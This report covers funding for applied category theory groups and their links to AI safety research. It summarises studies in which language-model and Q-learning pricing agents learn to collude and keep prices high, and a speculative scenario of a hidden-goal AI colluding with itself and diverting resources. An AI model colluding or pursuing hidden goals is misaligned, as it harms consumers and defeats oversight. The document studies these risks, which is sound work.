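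His account partly supports Master's warning about motives, since the project's purpose became more military after the mathematicians had joined. But the plan may have changed without anyone having lied, and this was only one project. The account is also mixed evidence about whether the mathematics is useful. DARPA clearly believed abstract mathematics could help it, but here the mathematics was still too abstract to apply without a lot more work.

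Master replied that the aim was to change future decisions, not to shame people for past ones. Master wrote that everyone is complicit to some extent, but that too many mathematicians use this as a reason to draw no line. Baez doubted that the article would persuade people who already trusted the military. He cited a survey in which 72% of Americans expressed confidence in the military and 51% in the medical system.

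Baez (2020) raised the question on the category theorists' online forum, in *military funding of category theory*. Jules Hedges remarked that the tradition of military support went back at least to Napoleon. Fawzi Hreiki thought individuals could probably refuse the money, but that this would require personal sacrifice. Fabrizio Genovese accepted that some people have no other source of funding, but he saw a big difference between taking the money quietly and taking it while calling for an alternative. He also noted that the military has a much smaller role in European society, which makes the choice easier for researchers in Glasgow than for those in California.

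### Private donors

Topos names six major donors, including the quantum computing company Quantinuum, but again gives no amounts. Quantinuum's chief executive, Ilyas Khan, led Topos's board in 2022, according to the Topos Institute's *Annual Report 2022* (2022).

Three of Topos's other supporters have given money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF): Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and Blake Borgeson. SFF itself is on the list of grant-makers, and so is Atlas Computing, which has received SFF money. Topos's supporters are therefore less independent of one another than the length of the list suggests.

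Another possible source of funding, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, disappeared in 2022. The Topos Institute's *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) describes a funding relationship with the foundation that Topos had by then declined. Topos published it on 19 November, days after the exchange went bankrupt.

### Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF doesn't have a large fund of its own. It runs a process that recommends grants, and wealthy donors then decide whether to pay them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these recommendations for Topos:

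| Round | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2020 | McCaleb | $144,000 | Conditional support |
| Second half of 2020 | Tallinn | $151,000 | Conditional support |
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn | $450,000 | General support |
| First half of 2022 | Tallinn | $397,000 | General support |
| Second half of 2022 | Tallinn | $653,000 | General support |
| First half of 2023 | Tallinn | $69,000 | General support |
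| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn | $4,000 | General support |
| Initiative Committee, 2024 | Tallinn | $100,000 | General support |
| Initiative Committee, 2024 | Tallinn | $300,000 | CatColab |
| 2024 | Tallinn | $213,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Tallinn | $200,000 + $20,000‡ | General support |
| 2026 | Tallinn | $6,000 + $418,000‡ | General support |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $219,000 | General support |

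The total is $3.34 million, of which $438,000 is in matching pledges (marked ‡) that Topos can claim only by raising money elsewhere. SFF lists the Initiative Committee's grants separately from those of its regular rounds. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a donor in the 2026 round.

About four-fifths of this money is for general support, which Topos can save or spend on things like rent and research that no agency has asked for. General support can therefore be more useful for building reserves than a larger sum in reimbursed costs. But SFF's support is erratic. Its recommendations fell from $1.05 million in 2022 to $73,000 in 2023, and Topos's private income fell by about a quarter in its next accounting year. The two falls may be connected, but neither organisation publishes payment dates.

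SFF's recommendation process may explain some of the variation. Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. For example, an evaluator might consider the first $100,000 for Topos very valuable and the next $100,000 much less so. The donor decides how far to trust each evaluator, and software converts these judgments into amounts.

The evaluators change regularly, and a few of them can greatly affect a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that $211,000 of that year's $220,000 for Topos came from the Freedom Track, a panel of three people. The six evaluators on the main panel recommended $7,000. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also suggested that other donors give Topos money beyond what Tallinn was giving.

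In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also recommended $30,000 to Tallinn University of Technology for the ninth Applied Category Theory conference, which the university hosted in July. Of this, $4,000 was from Jaan Tallinn and $26,000 from Moskovitz. SFF planned to announce the round's results in September, so the organisers either received an advance or had to cover the costs until the money arrived. SFF lists no grants to the Strathclyde group, the CyberCat Institute, Symbolica or Glaive.

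### What a matching pledge is worth

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in 2025 to encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on its own donors. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the rules. Applicants propose a matching rate, a fundraising target and a deadline. They get more weight in the calculation if they accept a pledge instead of an ordinary grant. A lower rate gives them more weight but requires them to raise more.

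SFF's list doesn't give the rate that Topos chose. The amount it would have to raise to claim the full $418,000 varies widely with that rate:

| Rate | Paid for each outside dollar | Outside donations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0.25 | $1,672,000 |
| 1 | $1 | $418,000 |
| 4 | $4 | $104,500 |

Topos can claim part of the pledge if it raises less, as long as each quarterly payment is at least $10,000. The latest standard deadline is 30 September of the year after the announcement. Foundations and companies count as outside donors, but the round's own donors don't, so Moskovitz's $219,000 can't help Topos claim Tallinn's pledge. Payments under government contracts probably don't count either, because they aren't donations. The pledges aren't legally binding.

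To receive the full pledge at a matching rate of 1, Topos would need new donations worth almost half its private income for the year to September 2025. Its 2026 recommendations total $643,000 with the pledge and $225,000 without it. The lower figure is close to the $200,000 and $213,000 recommended in the main rounds of the previous two years, so the increase depends almost entirely on Topos's fundraising.

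Topos is also a small recipient by SFF's standards. The fund expected donors to distribute $63.64 million through the 2026 round. The most Topos could receive is about 1% of that, and the part without a matching condition is about 0.35%. Recommendations for Atlas Computing in the same round total $2.78 million.

### Four kinds of money

In February 2025, Baez wrote that applied category theorists were flocking to AI "because that's where the money is". The funding amounts support his claim, although the largest came with demands that had little to do with category theory.

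| Kind of money | Size | Duration | What the funder wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grants and contracts | $1.77 million to Topos in a year | Often two to five years | Agreed work, approved spending and records open to audit |
| AI safety philanthropy | $4,000 to $653,000 a round for Topos | One round at a time | Usually no particular project, but sometimes matching donations |
| Venture capital | $31 million to Symbolica in 2024 | Until the company spends it | Part ownership and a chance of very large profits |
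| Spin-off revenue | Unpublished | As long as customers pay | A product or service worth buying |

Symbolica's single funding round would cover Topos's spending for more than 12 years at the 2025 rate, and is about nine times the total SFF has recommended for Topos since 2020. But investors need a company that grows fast, and within two years Symbolica's main product was software for other companies' language models.

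Government money usually lasts longer than a philanthropic grant, but an agency can change its aims mid-project. DARPA did so on Baez's project, and ARIA did when it moved most of its theorists out of the centre of Safeguarded AI. Researchers who are funded by spin-off revenue have no outside funder to satisfy, but they have to spend time on work customers want, such as airline pricing.

None of the four is well suited to a problem like dependent optics, on which the Strathclyde team worked for two years without finishing a paper. Doctoral studentships are better suited because they last longer and mainly require a thesis at the end. Gavranović's and Capucci's each lasted at least four years.

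## How do these groups relate to the AI safety community?

These groups share donors, people and ideas with the AI safety community, the researchers, organisations and funders who aim to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The shared donors are the easiest to document, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations. The shared ideas are harder to judge. The CyberCat Institute published three posts on AI safety between December 2023 and March 2024, and seems to have finished none of the research they describe. Topos's contacts with safety researchers began earlier than CyberCat's and involve more people.

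### A warning about shared AI

The CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity*, the first of the three posts, is about AI systems that set prices and manage supply chains. Economists usually assume that companies make their own decisions. The institute argues that this assumption fails when many companies buy the same pricing software or call the same language model, because "decisions that look independent are secretly connected".

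The institute worried mainly about accidents, such as software keeping prices high without anyone planning it. More speculatively, it warned that a single AI with a hidden goal, making decisions for many companies, could collude with itself and divert resources for years through supply chains too complex to inspect. The institute proposed simulating markets in the Open Game Engine, with language models as the players, to give regulators some evidence.

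The weakest step in the argument is the inference from similarity to connection. Two companies that call the same language model start two separate computations, and neither computation has access to the other. The companies may well make similar choices, but those choices don't have to be collusive. In the earlier pricing example, each shop earns more by undercutting the other, so if both reason this way, both charge the low price. They collude only if they somehow learn not to undercut each other.

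### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple software learns this. They put two simulated sellers in a market and let each set its prices by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. A Q-learning seller keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and so 3,375 entries in the table. After every round the seller corrects one entry:

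new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and δ (0.95 here) sets the weight given to later profits. The sellers first chose prices at random, then relied more and more on their tables. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the result with an index:

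Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the two-shop example, each shop earns £200 under competition and £300 if both keep prices high, so an average profit of £280 would give an index of 0.8. In the experiment, the index ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

The sellers had also learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other charged low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. In the two-shop example, a shop gains £100 once by undercutting, then loses £100 in each of the two rounds of low prices that follow. Punishment works only on sellers that give weight to future profits, and when Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16.

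Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average in the middle of the range of settings. Calvano and colleagues left open whether this was realistic. Newer methods may shorten the learning time, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning in some runs.

### What happens when the sellers train separately

A company would probably train its pricing software privately and then use it against a competitor's software that it had not encountered in training. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) tested this case, and the CyberCat Institute calls the result "our research". Philipp Zahn also develops the Open Game Engine.

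They trained many pairs of Q-learning sellers in nearly the same market, with 20 possible prices and eight cost levels. Then they split up the pairs and matched sellers from different training runs.

| Test | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Against the training partner | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| Against a seller from another run | About 0 |
| Against a seller from another run with different costs | 72% lower than in training, on average |
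| Against a new seller, after much more learning | Fairly high again |

Each pair had developed its own pattern of punishment and forgiveness. A seller from another pair responded differently to the same prices, even when both pairs had settled on the same high price. Eschenbaum and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the sellers had learned to deal with one particular partner.

The institute's post reports that the effect disappears with independent training, but it leaves out the last row of the table and a test in which the sellers could see only their own previous price. In that test, the sellers learned simpler strategies, and those that had learned to charge high prices kept doing so against a seller they hadn't trained with. But a seller that can't see its competitor's price can't punish a price cut, so Calvano and colleagues probably wouldn't call this collusion.

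Eschenbaum and colleagues concluded that the main danger is companies coordinating the design of their algorithms before they enter the market. One example they give is competitors that buy from the same supplier. So their reply to the 2020 experiment partly supports the institute's warning about shared software, even though it makes accidental collusion look less likely.

### Tests with language models

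In 2023 the institute wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about language models in this role. Economists have since run many of the experiments it had in mind. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of models to maximise long-term profit and gave them the history of prices, but not the rule that determined demand. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, without the long training that Q-learning needs. Instructions that stressed long-term profit led to nearly monopoly profits. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices can increase sales, the models set lower prices, but still above the competitive level.

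Fish and colleagues also tested one cause directly by stopping a simulation, replacing a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and resuming the simulation. The model then charged much more than it did without the change. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for sellers that use different algorithms.

Do the sellers have to use the same AI? Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied one difference at a time, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1:

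| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Different goals and different information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model led and the smaller one followed.

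*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) came closest to testing the institute's claim. Lee tested 11 combinations of cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. Four copies of GPT gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

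Mixing the models didn't generally reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which companies chose quantities instead of prices, and pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

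The institute was therefore right that AI sellers can keep prices high without being told to, but they don't need to share one AI to do so, and sharing one doesn't guarantee it. The GPT result also counts against the idea that copies of a model will automatically collude, although Lee used small models with almost no time to reason. None of these experiments tests the institute's other concern, that companies relying on one AI might all make the same mistake at once.

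The institute doesn't seem to have published the simulations it proposed. The closest work it lists is its project on collusion between pricing algorithms.

### Local safety in a connected world

In the second post, *How to Stay Locally Safe in a Global World*, Jade (2024) asks how someone can keep a machine safe when other people's machines affect it. The post first appeared on Jade's own blog.

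A state machine has a set of states and a rule that gives the possible next states. Let I be the states in which it may start and P the states its owner considers safe. For any set of states A, let ■A be everything the machine can reach from A in one step. Everything it can ever reach is then

I ∪ ■I ∪ ■■I ∪ …

and the machine is safe if all of this lies within P.

For example, suppose a warehouse can be full, low or empty, and its owner wants to avoid "empty". On its own, the warehouse is safe, because it goes from full to full or low, and from low back to full. But its stock level also affects a supplier. When the warehouse is full, the supplier works normally and the next delivery fills it. When it is low, the owner sends a rush order, which delays the delivery and leaves the warehouse empty.

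| Route | Possible results, starting from full |
|---|---|
| Warehouse alone, any number of steps | Full or low |
| Warehouse → supplier → warehouse | Full |
| Warehouse → warehouse → supplier → warehouse | Full or empty |

The third route is unsafe, even though the warehouse's own rule never leads to "empty". Jade describes such a world as a graph, with a machine at each point and an arrow wherever one machine affects another. The proposed theorem is that a machine is safe exactly when every route that leaves it and comes back ends in a safe state.

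This is plausible, because anything that can happen to the warehouse happens along some route, but it mostly restates the problem. Jade wanted to avoid calculating every reachable state by brute force, yet a loop between two machines gives infinitely many routes, and the post doesn't give a quicker way to check them.

The definitions also need repair. Jade collects the comparisons between sets of states into a poset, an ordering in which everything must be less than or equal to itself. But by the post's definition, the set containing only "full" is not less than or equal to itself, because a full warehouse can become low. Another limitation is that the supplier's effect depends on the supplier's state but not on the warehouse's, so a late delivery has the same possible results whether the warehouse was full or nearly empty.

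Jade called the proof "half-completed" and promised to explain more later. In November 2025 the CyberCat Institute's *Archive of category 'AI safety'* contained only the same three posts. Other category theorists have made more progress on the general problem, including Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers with their work on Lyapunov functions.

### Preferences built into a network

The third post, *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, was written for the CyberCat Institute and came out in March 2024, shortly after the position paper on categorical deep learning. It aims to apply the paper's method to an AI system's preferences, meaning the states of the world the system tries to bring about or avoid.

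The two-pixel layer described earlier keeps its symmetry whatever values its two weights take in training. The author hoped to find architectures that would guarantee a preference in the same way, so that a system would avoid certain outcomes "no matter what it learns". The architecture would be the first of several defences, and developers would still monitor the system in use.

But the condition on the pixels relates a layer's inputs to its outputs, both of which the designer controls, while a preference is about the world outside the network. Suppose a delivery robot's architecture guarantees that it never chooses a movement it expects to cause a collision. If the robot mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, it will drive into the door without breaking the guarantee.

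The author acknowledged this problem, writing that such a system can only be as safe as its internal model is accurate and might also learn to deceive itself. People could write the model by hand, as David Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme planned to do with help from AI. The author preferred to have the system learn its model, using methods with proven accuracy. Such methods would need to work at a very large scale, and the post doesn't explain how.

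A second gap is the relation between preference and loss. Preferences guide a system's actions, but training only reduces its loss, and a system with a low loss may not have the preference its designer intended. The author proposed to study this relation first but had no funding for the project. A later post on the CyberCat Institute's blog discussed the similar question of how objective functions relate to the behaviour of trained models. The institute has announced neither funding for the original project nor an architecture with invariant preferences.

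### A summit with MIRI

Topos's best-documented contact with safety researchers is a summit it held in May 2021 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a centre of agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents, goals and rational choice, which its researchers pursue to make advanced AI safe. David Spivak of Topos organised the summit with Andrew Critch and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant. It took place online on six days over three weeks, with money from the Long Term Future Fund, according to Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*.

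Many of the people who later connected the two fields were already involved. The organisers shared a recording of Dalrymple and Jaan Tallinn, a donor to Topos, discussing where category theory might help with AI safety. Myers and Sophie Libkind gave talks. Four years later, Baez listed Myers, Libkind and Spivak on the Topos project for Safeguarded AI. These ties are therefore older than the British programme and its grants.

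Garrabrant's talk was about finite factored sets, a way of splitting a set of possible outcomes into independent factors. For instance, the four results of tossing two coins can be split into the first coin and the second coin, or into the first coin and whether the two coins match. Most theories of causation start from variables that somebody has already chosen. Garrabrant makes that choice part of the mathematics, and can sometimes prove from statistical data that one thing causes another.

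The two groups had trouble talking to each other. When a safety researcher wanted to control AI, a category theorist might ask whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. When someone brought up an AI that pursues a harmful goal at any cost, category theorists replied that a profit-maximising corporation might already be one. Hirsh, a category theorist who attended as the summit's recorder, sympathised with these questions but thought they must be frustrating. In most of the conversations he watched, he didn't hear the category theorists offer tools for the safety researchers' problems.

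He suggested a second summit where both groups would test whether any of the new abstractions worked. He also thought several talks had begun to supply the missing tools by replacing broad assumptions about truth or intelligence with more specific mathematical structure.

### What Topos researchers think of AI risk

Spivak considered fully developed, uncontrolled AI quite dangerous, according to Hirsh's summary of his talk. But he also asked whether people were already handing great power to less developed forms of intelligence that nobody controls, such as corporations, cultures and computers. In his abstract on the Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* page, he proposed paying less attention to individual agents and to utility functions, which rank outcomes by how much an agent wants them.

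This fits Topos's broader aim of helping people cooperate, but it differs from the usual worry in AI safety, which is that a particular AI system will have the wrong goal. On mathematics, the summit's report also states that AI is very unlikely to help humanity flourish if people build it without understanding ideas such as agency and control.

Topos makes modest claims about its wider benefits. The Topos Institute's *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (2026) reprints part of a *Quanta* column by Natalie Wolchover, who sees promise in applied category theory but writes that "time will tell" whether it helps humanity or the planet.

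### Agent foundations adopts some of the mathematics

Contacts continued on a smaller scale after the summit. In the March 2022 message *Infrabayesianism*, Rogers (2022) told members of the category theorists' forum about a job writing AI safety teaching materials on infra-Bayesianism, an extension of the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. Rogers labelled the message "Not category theory", called the safety research community "rather fragmented" and said few people could follow its advanced mathematics.

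Four years later the label fitted less well. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, a pseudonymous member, Moby-Dick (2026), asked the forum who was using category theory for AI alignment. Jonty Male replied that researchers in agent foundations were using more and more tools from category theory, including in infra-Bayesianism. He added that people at "the current conference" were discussing a paper Capucci had co-written.

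Male didn't name the conference. He wrote on 5 March 2026, during a meeting on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. Iliad's *Announcing* had invited applications for about 35 places at that meeting and listed sessions on decision theory, causality and world models.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an idea these groups share with AI safety researchers. An old slogan in cybernetics is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Safety researchers care about the similar question of whether an AI that reliably achieves its goals must contain a model of the world.

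Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a map from a system to a simpler one that agrees with how both change. If the systems have no inputs, every state x must satisfy

μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x)

and every state of the simpler system must correspond to at least one state of the original.

Suppose the sky passes through dawn, noon, dusk and midnight in turn. A device that alternates between "twilight" and "not twilight" models this cycle. If dawn and noon count as "light" and dusk and midnight as "dark", a device with those two states doesn't model the cycle, because "light" sometimes leads to "light" (dawn to noon) and sometimes to "dark" (noon to dusk).

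According to the internal model principle, a controller that always brings its surroundings to a desired state and keeps them there must, under some further assumptions, contain a model of whatever is disturbing it. Baltieri and colleagues show that this model can also count as a simple kind of Bayesian reasoner, though its beliefs don't really depend on what it observes.

The result still doesn't apply directly to AI safety. Baltieri and colleagues find one of its standard assumptions hard to justify. Another standard assumption is that the controller can't affect the source of the disturbances, whereas safety researchers worry about AI systems that change the world around them.

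### Is the mathematics too far from real AI systems?

The pricing experiments support this objection. Fish, Keppo, Lee and their colleagues tested one of the CyberCat Institute's main concerns by prompting language models and recording the prices they set, without needing category theory or the Open Game Engine.

Dalrymple has changed direction since stepping down as programme director. *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, quotes him calling himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". By then he had turned to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, as a route to AI systems that cooperate.

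One reply is that agent foundations has always been long-term work. Male described it as a search for the right definitions of things like agents and concepts. Such definitions aren't expected to improve this year's models, though they may not arrive in time. There is a better reply for Safeguarded AI, which Baez described in the same discussion as "not exactly about" alignment. Its proof checks don't depend on understanding how a neural network works inside, so they can be used on software written by today's models. This makes the objection much stronger against the CyberCat Institute's proposals than against ARIA's work on cybersecurity.

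### Is safety a label for funded mathematics?

Category theorists have used similar mathematics for very different funders. Baez (2024) wrote that Topos was "so far largely funded by the US military and a few tech billionaires". A year later, he described its British branch as largely funded by ARIA. Two of the CyberCat Institute's three posts propose research, one of those asks for funding, and the series ended with the third post. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the researchers were describing their existing work in terms that would appeal to a new group of donors.

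The dates are evidence against the simplest version of this account. Topos was discussing AI risk with MIRI three years before ARIA's first call for theory proposals. The University of St. Gallen and the Hasler Foundation funded the research on pricing by Eschenbaum and colleagues, who presented it as economics. General mathematics is designed to have many uses, so it isn't suspicious that several funders want it.

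Whether safety researchers use the results matters more than the motives of the people who produced them. There is some evidence that they do, but not much. A few agent foundations researchers discuss papers by people from this field, and ARIA has kept the double operadic theory of systems central to Safeguarded AI. The CyberCat Institute's posts show no comparable use.

### Could better architectures do more harm than good?

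In the post *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, a member of the forum LessWrong raised the possibility that better architectures might make AI more capable faster than they make it easier to verify. The member also noted that Symbolica didn't present its work as AI safety, although many people behind the company had links to Topos, which had hosted talks by Garrabrant and Critch. John Baez has also worried about what would happen if Symbolica's technology worked.

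The CyberCat Institute's blog gives this concern some basis. The post on invariant preferences welcomes categorical deep learning as a possible "watershed moment" for applied category theory. In July 2026 the institute's site also listed a post outlining "my proposal for how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence), with a summary that doesn't mention safety.

Gavranović and Lessard's promise of interpretable and verifiable models addresses this concern only if developers use the added structure to check their models, not just to build stronger ones. In August 2024, Baez thought that applied category theory was currently no riskier than other applied mathematics. So far that seems right, because nobody has published a categorical architecture that outperforms the usual ones. Until someone does, both the danger and the promised safety gains remain hypothetical.
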